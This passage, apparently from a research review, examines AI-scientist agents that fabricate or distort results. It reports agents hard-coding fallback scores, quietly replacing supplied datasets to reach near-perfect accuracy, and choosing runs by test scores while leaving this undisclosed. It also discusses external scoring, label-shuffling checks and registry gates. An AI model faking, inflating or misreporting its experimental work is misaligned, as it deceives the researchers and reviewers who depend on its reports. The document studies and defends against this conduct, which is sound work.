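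The count of eight comes from a language-model judge that could read the code and logs. Human reviewers, who mostly read only the papers, caught some cases because the values were implausible. One noticed a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should have scored about 0.5.

Chen and colleagues also looked for faked results in papers by their own system, MLR-Agent, and by The AI Scientist v2. They found them in more than half of MLR-Agent's ten papers and nearly all of v2's ten. People confirmed the evidence that two judge models had flagged, so the count leaves out faked results that both judges missed. The judges also disagreed about which system's papers were sounder. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave v2's papers an average soundness score of 5.0 out of 10 and MLR-Agent's 2.0, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave v2's 2.4 and MLR-Agent's 5.6.

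These results are from early 2025, and later evidence is mixed. *Into the Unknown* rarely found hard-coded values, but its agents started from working code and so had less need to fake a run. *FABSCORE* traced about 7.5% of the claims it audited to code that simulated or hard-coded part of an experiment. The two studies measure different things, but together they suggest that stronger agents with working code rarely fake results this way, while other systems still do.

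An agent can also run a real experiment on the wrong data. Luo and colleagues gave The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, another open-source system, a classification task. They secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a method that learned the true rule could score only about 80% or 70%. In four of 20 runs, v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. It had replaced the supplied dataset with a smaller sample or one it had generated itself, and it didn't always disclose this in its papers. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and didn't disclose it in either paper.

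Scanning the code before it runs can catch the crudest fakes, such as a constant passed to the reporting function, but it can easily miss a fake value that the code computes, like the one in the script above. A better test is to shuffle the training labels and run the experiment again. A real classifier's accuracy should fall to chance, but the fallback in this script would still report about 0.81.

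For experiments with known correct answers, the system can prevent most such faking by separating prediction from scoring. The experiment code saves a prediction for each test image, and a program outside the sandbox computes the accuracy. Only that program has the test labels, so the experiment code can't simply produce a high score by making up a number. A hash of the test set would also reveal a swapped dataset. This design doesn't work for measurements such as running time or the output of a physical simulation, which have no list of correct answers to withhold.

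### Experiments that can't answer the question

For topic T10, AutoResearchClaw produced a paper whose numbers were all in the log but were uninformative. The system compared eight methods of cross-validation on small samples. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will perform on new data by repeatedly training it on one part of a dataset and testing it on the rest. All eight methods had an estimation bias and a variance of exactly zero.

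These zeros aren't believable, because estimates from small samples nearly always vary. The code had probably failed to apply eight different procedures, or had computed the bias incorrectly. The number gate still passed the zeros because they were real logged values. The registry held 51 metrics for this run, and none showed a difference between the strategies.

Another of the system's checks had flagged the identical pairs of conditions and the zero variance, but it only issued a warning, and the run continued. The system's quality check gave the finished paper 4 out of 10.

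Liu and colleagues compare this run with one that received scripted human guidance. The guidance asked the system to verify that the strategies gave different results, to keep the slowest one within the time budget, and to claim only what was in the logs. The guided run recorded differing results for nine strategies, and its paper scored 8. With only one run of each kind, we can't tell which instruction caused the difference.

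AutoResearchClaw's prompts also require a small pilot with two conditions and three to five seeds. If the main metric doesn't vary between conditions, the experiment code should print a warning and make the task harder or easier before the full run. However, the language model writes this test and may write it badly. It would be safer for the program that builds the registry to compare the conditions' results. If they are all identical, it can mark the entries "void", and the number gate can reject any comparison that cites them.

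The rule has to allow for ties that happen by chance. On 100 test images, two unrelated methods that are each right about 80% of the time get exactly the same score on about 7% of runs. A tie on all three seeds would occur in about one in 3,000 studies, or more often if the methods tend to fail on the same images. The program should therefore compare every seed, and preferably the individual predictions, before it marks an experiment as void.

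Results that differ can also be useless if they are all close to chance. The classification task that Luo and colleagues designed has two equally common classes, so guessing gives 50%. Five of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs reported a test accuracy between 49.8% and 50.4%, which suggests those methods had learned nothing. An ablation of such a method would only compare one set of guesses with another. A simple baseline scored 95% on a clean dataset of the same kind, so the task was learnable.

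As controls, each study should include random guessing and a simple method known to work. If the simple method fails, the setup is probably broken. If the new method does no better than guessing, the paper can report that, but it shouldn't include conclusions based on the method's ablations.

### Reporting only the best run

A system that tries many variants and reports the best one can print a correct number and still mislead. Suppose that n variants are equally good, with a true accuracy μ, and that chance gives their test scores a standard deviation σ. The best score will on average be about

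μ + cₙσ,

where cₙ is 1.16 for five variants and 2.25 for 50. With μ = 0.81 and 1,000 test images, σ is √(0.81 × 0.19 / 1000), or 0.0124. The best of five then scores about 0.824 on average and the best of 50 about 0.838, although none is better than the others. The new method's whole gain in the invented study was 0.008. Variants tested on the same images tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect is usually smaller than this formula suggests.

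Luo and colleagues tested whether AI scientist systems choose what to report in this way. From each of 20 projects, they took five candidate experiments whose training, validation and test scores all gave the same ranking. In a second version, they reversed only the test scores, so the candidate with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates from both versions. Each system made 200 choices per version.

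| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems clearly used the test scores, and v2 relied on them more. But the reversed scores are an extreme case, since validation and test results rarely disagree so completely. The experiment shows that test scores drive the choice, but it doesn't measure how much this inflates the results in typical papers.

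Dataset choice can introduce a similar bias before any experiment runs. When v2 could see the best published score for each of 20 datasets, 47% of its selections were from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% without those scores. A registry of results can't reveal this because it has no entries for datasets the system never used.

More recent agents also report selectively. Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarize InnovationEval, a 2026 case study by Owen, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that went beyond the task's rules.

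An auditor can seldom detect selection from the paper alone, because the paper omits the other runs. To measure how much the full record helps, Luo and colleagues gave a language model 200 projects for each of four faults, half of which had the fault, and asked it to find the affected ones.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all four faults | 51% | 74% |
| Correct verdicts, selection of the best result | 54% | 70% |
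| Cases of selection found | 32% | 67% |
| False alarms about selection | 25% | 27% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did little better than chance. Adding the logs and code roughly doubled the share of selection cases it found, but the false alarms remained. If one paper in ten had this fault, only about one in five of the auditor's flags would be right. The researchers inserted some of the other faults, such as data leakage, by hand, and real examples may be harder to spot.

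A program can do part of this work more reliably. If the registry records every attempt, code can print "best of 14 variants" beside the result, and the gate can reject the number if that phrase is missing. The system should also choose between variants on validation data and score only the final choice on test data. The external scoring program described above could enforce this by accepting only one submission per study.

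The evaluation rules in *The Agentic Scientist* cover much of this. They require one main score across tasks chosen in advance, and a fixed averaging method that must not drop failed seeds. The test results stay sealed until the system has chosen a final candidate, which it then retrains from scratch. Under the rules, a candidate's own report doesn't prove compliance, so a program outside the agent's control should enforce them.

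### Unstable and mistimed measurements

Sometimes the code runs the right experiment but measures it badly. *AutoResearch: Insight In, Hallucination Out*, a 2026 report from the developer EvoMap, includes such a case. The system it describes shares its name with the claim ledger described earlier. The system had to multiply two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices in under 200 milliseconds, and the result had to agree closely with two reference calculations. The time also had to be stable over ten trials, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean, s / x̄) below 20%.

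The first attempt was fast and accurate enough, but its timings varied too much, so the system rejected the result and looked for the cause. The code had confused CPU time, which adds up the time every processor core spends working, with wall-clock time, which is how long the user waits. If eight cores are busy for 3 milliseconds, the CPU time is 24 milliseconds. After correcting the error, the system measured 3.4 milliseconds.

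A number gate would have accepted the original timing, since the code had logged it. The stability test caught the problem only because the wrong clock gave erratic values. If the same number of cores had been busy in every trial, the CPU time would have been steady but still wrong. A second check should therefore compare the result with something known independently. Multiplying these matrices takes about 2.1 billion arithmetic operations, so a time of 3.4 milliseconds implies roughly 630 billion operations per second. A developer can check whether the processor can run that fast.

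Repeating a measurement until it looks stable is another form of selection. The system should rerun a measurement only after finding a cause for the instability, and it should keep the rejected result in the registry with the reason for rejecting it. In this system, a separate agent uses the plan and the recorded evidence to review important results. It does not see the reasoning of the agent that produced them, so it may be less likely to accept a convenient explanation.

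EvoMap counted four confirmed problems in its own system's work on this task and five to eight in the work of each of four other systems. This is weak evidence that its system makes fewer errors, because EvoMap ran the comparison itself and the gap to the next-best system was one problem on a single task. The case is better evidence that a stability test can catch an error.

### Does a strict writing stage move invention into the code?

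If the writing model can no longer type an invented number, the system may invent one at an earlier stage. A coding agent that has to deliver a result could write the fallback from the script above. The fake number would then have a source file, a seed and a code version, which would make it more convincing than a number typed into the paper.

Some parts of current systems could encourage a coding model to write scripts that log a fallback value when an experiment fails. AutoResearchClaw drafts a paper only if the experiments have produced a usable metric, and a repair loop rewrites code that fails. A model could satisfy both by making the script report a number whether or not the experiment worked. The system also turns past failures, including those its verification found, into advice for later runs. If that advice amounts to "make sure every run reports a metric", it could lead the model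 to add a fallback value. Liu and colleagues don't report that this has happened.

No published study appears to have measured such a shift. *MLR-Bench* shows that agents invent results in code, but an execution failure was enough to cause this in MLR-Agent, which had no number gate. *Into the Unknown* is weak evidence against a shift, since its agents had to make numbers traceable to a log and their code still rarely contained hard-coded values. But that requirement was only an instruction, and the benchmark had no comparison group without it.

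AutoResearchClaw's test with and without verification is the closest to a direct comparison, but it can't settle the question because the manual audit would have passed any value that the experiment code made up, since that value would be in the records. The system's scan for hard-coded metrics may have caught some of these values, but nobody reports how many it missed.

A direct test would run the same tasks with the gate on and off. Auditors who didn't know which setting was used would read the experiment code and rerun it with shuffled labels. If the gate raised the share of studies with faked code from 10% to 20%, researchers would need about 200 studies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. They could add a third group in which the gate is on but the system may write "not run" in the paper it submits. If faking rose only in the group without that option, the cause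 would be the demand for a result rather than the gate.

Even if a shift occurs, the gate may still make fabrication easier to detect. A faked experiment leaves code that someone can read and rerun, while a number typed into a paper often leaves no record of its source. This helps only if the system keeps the code and someone audits it.
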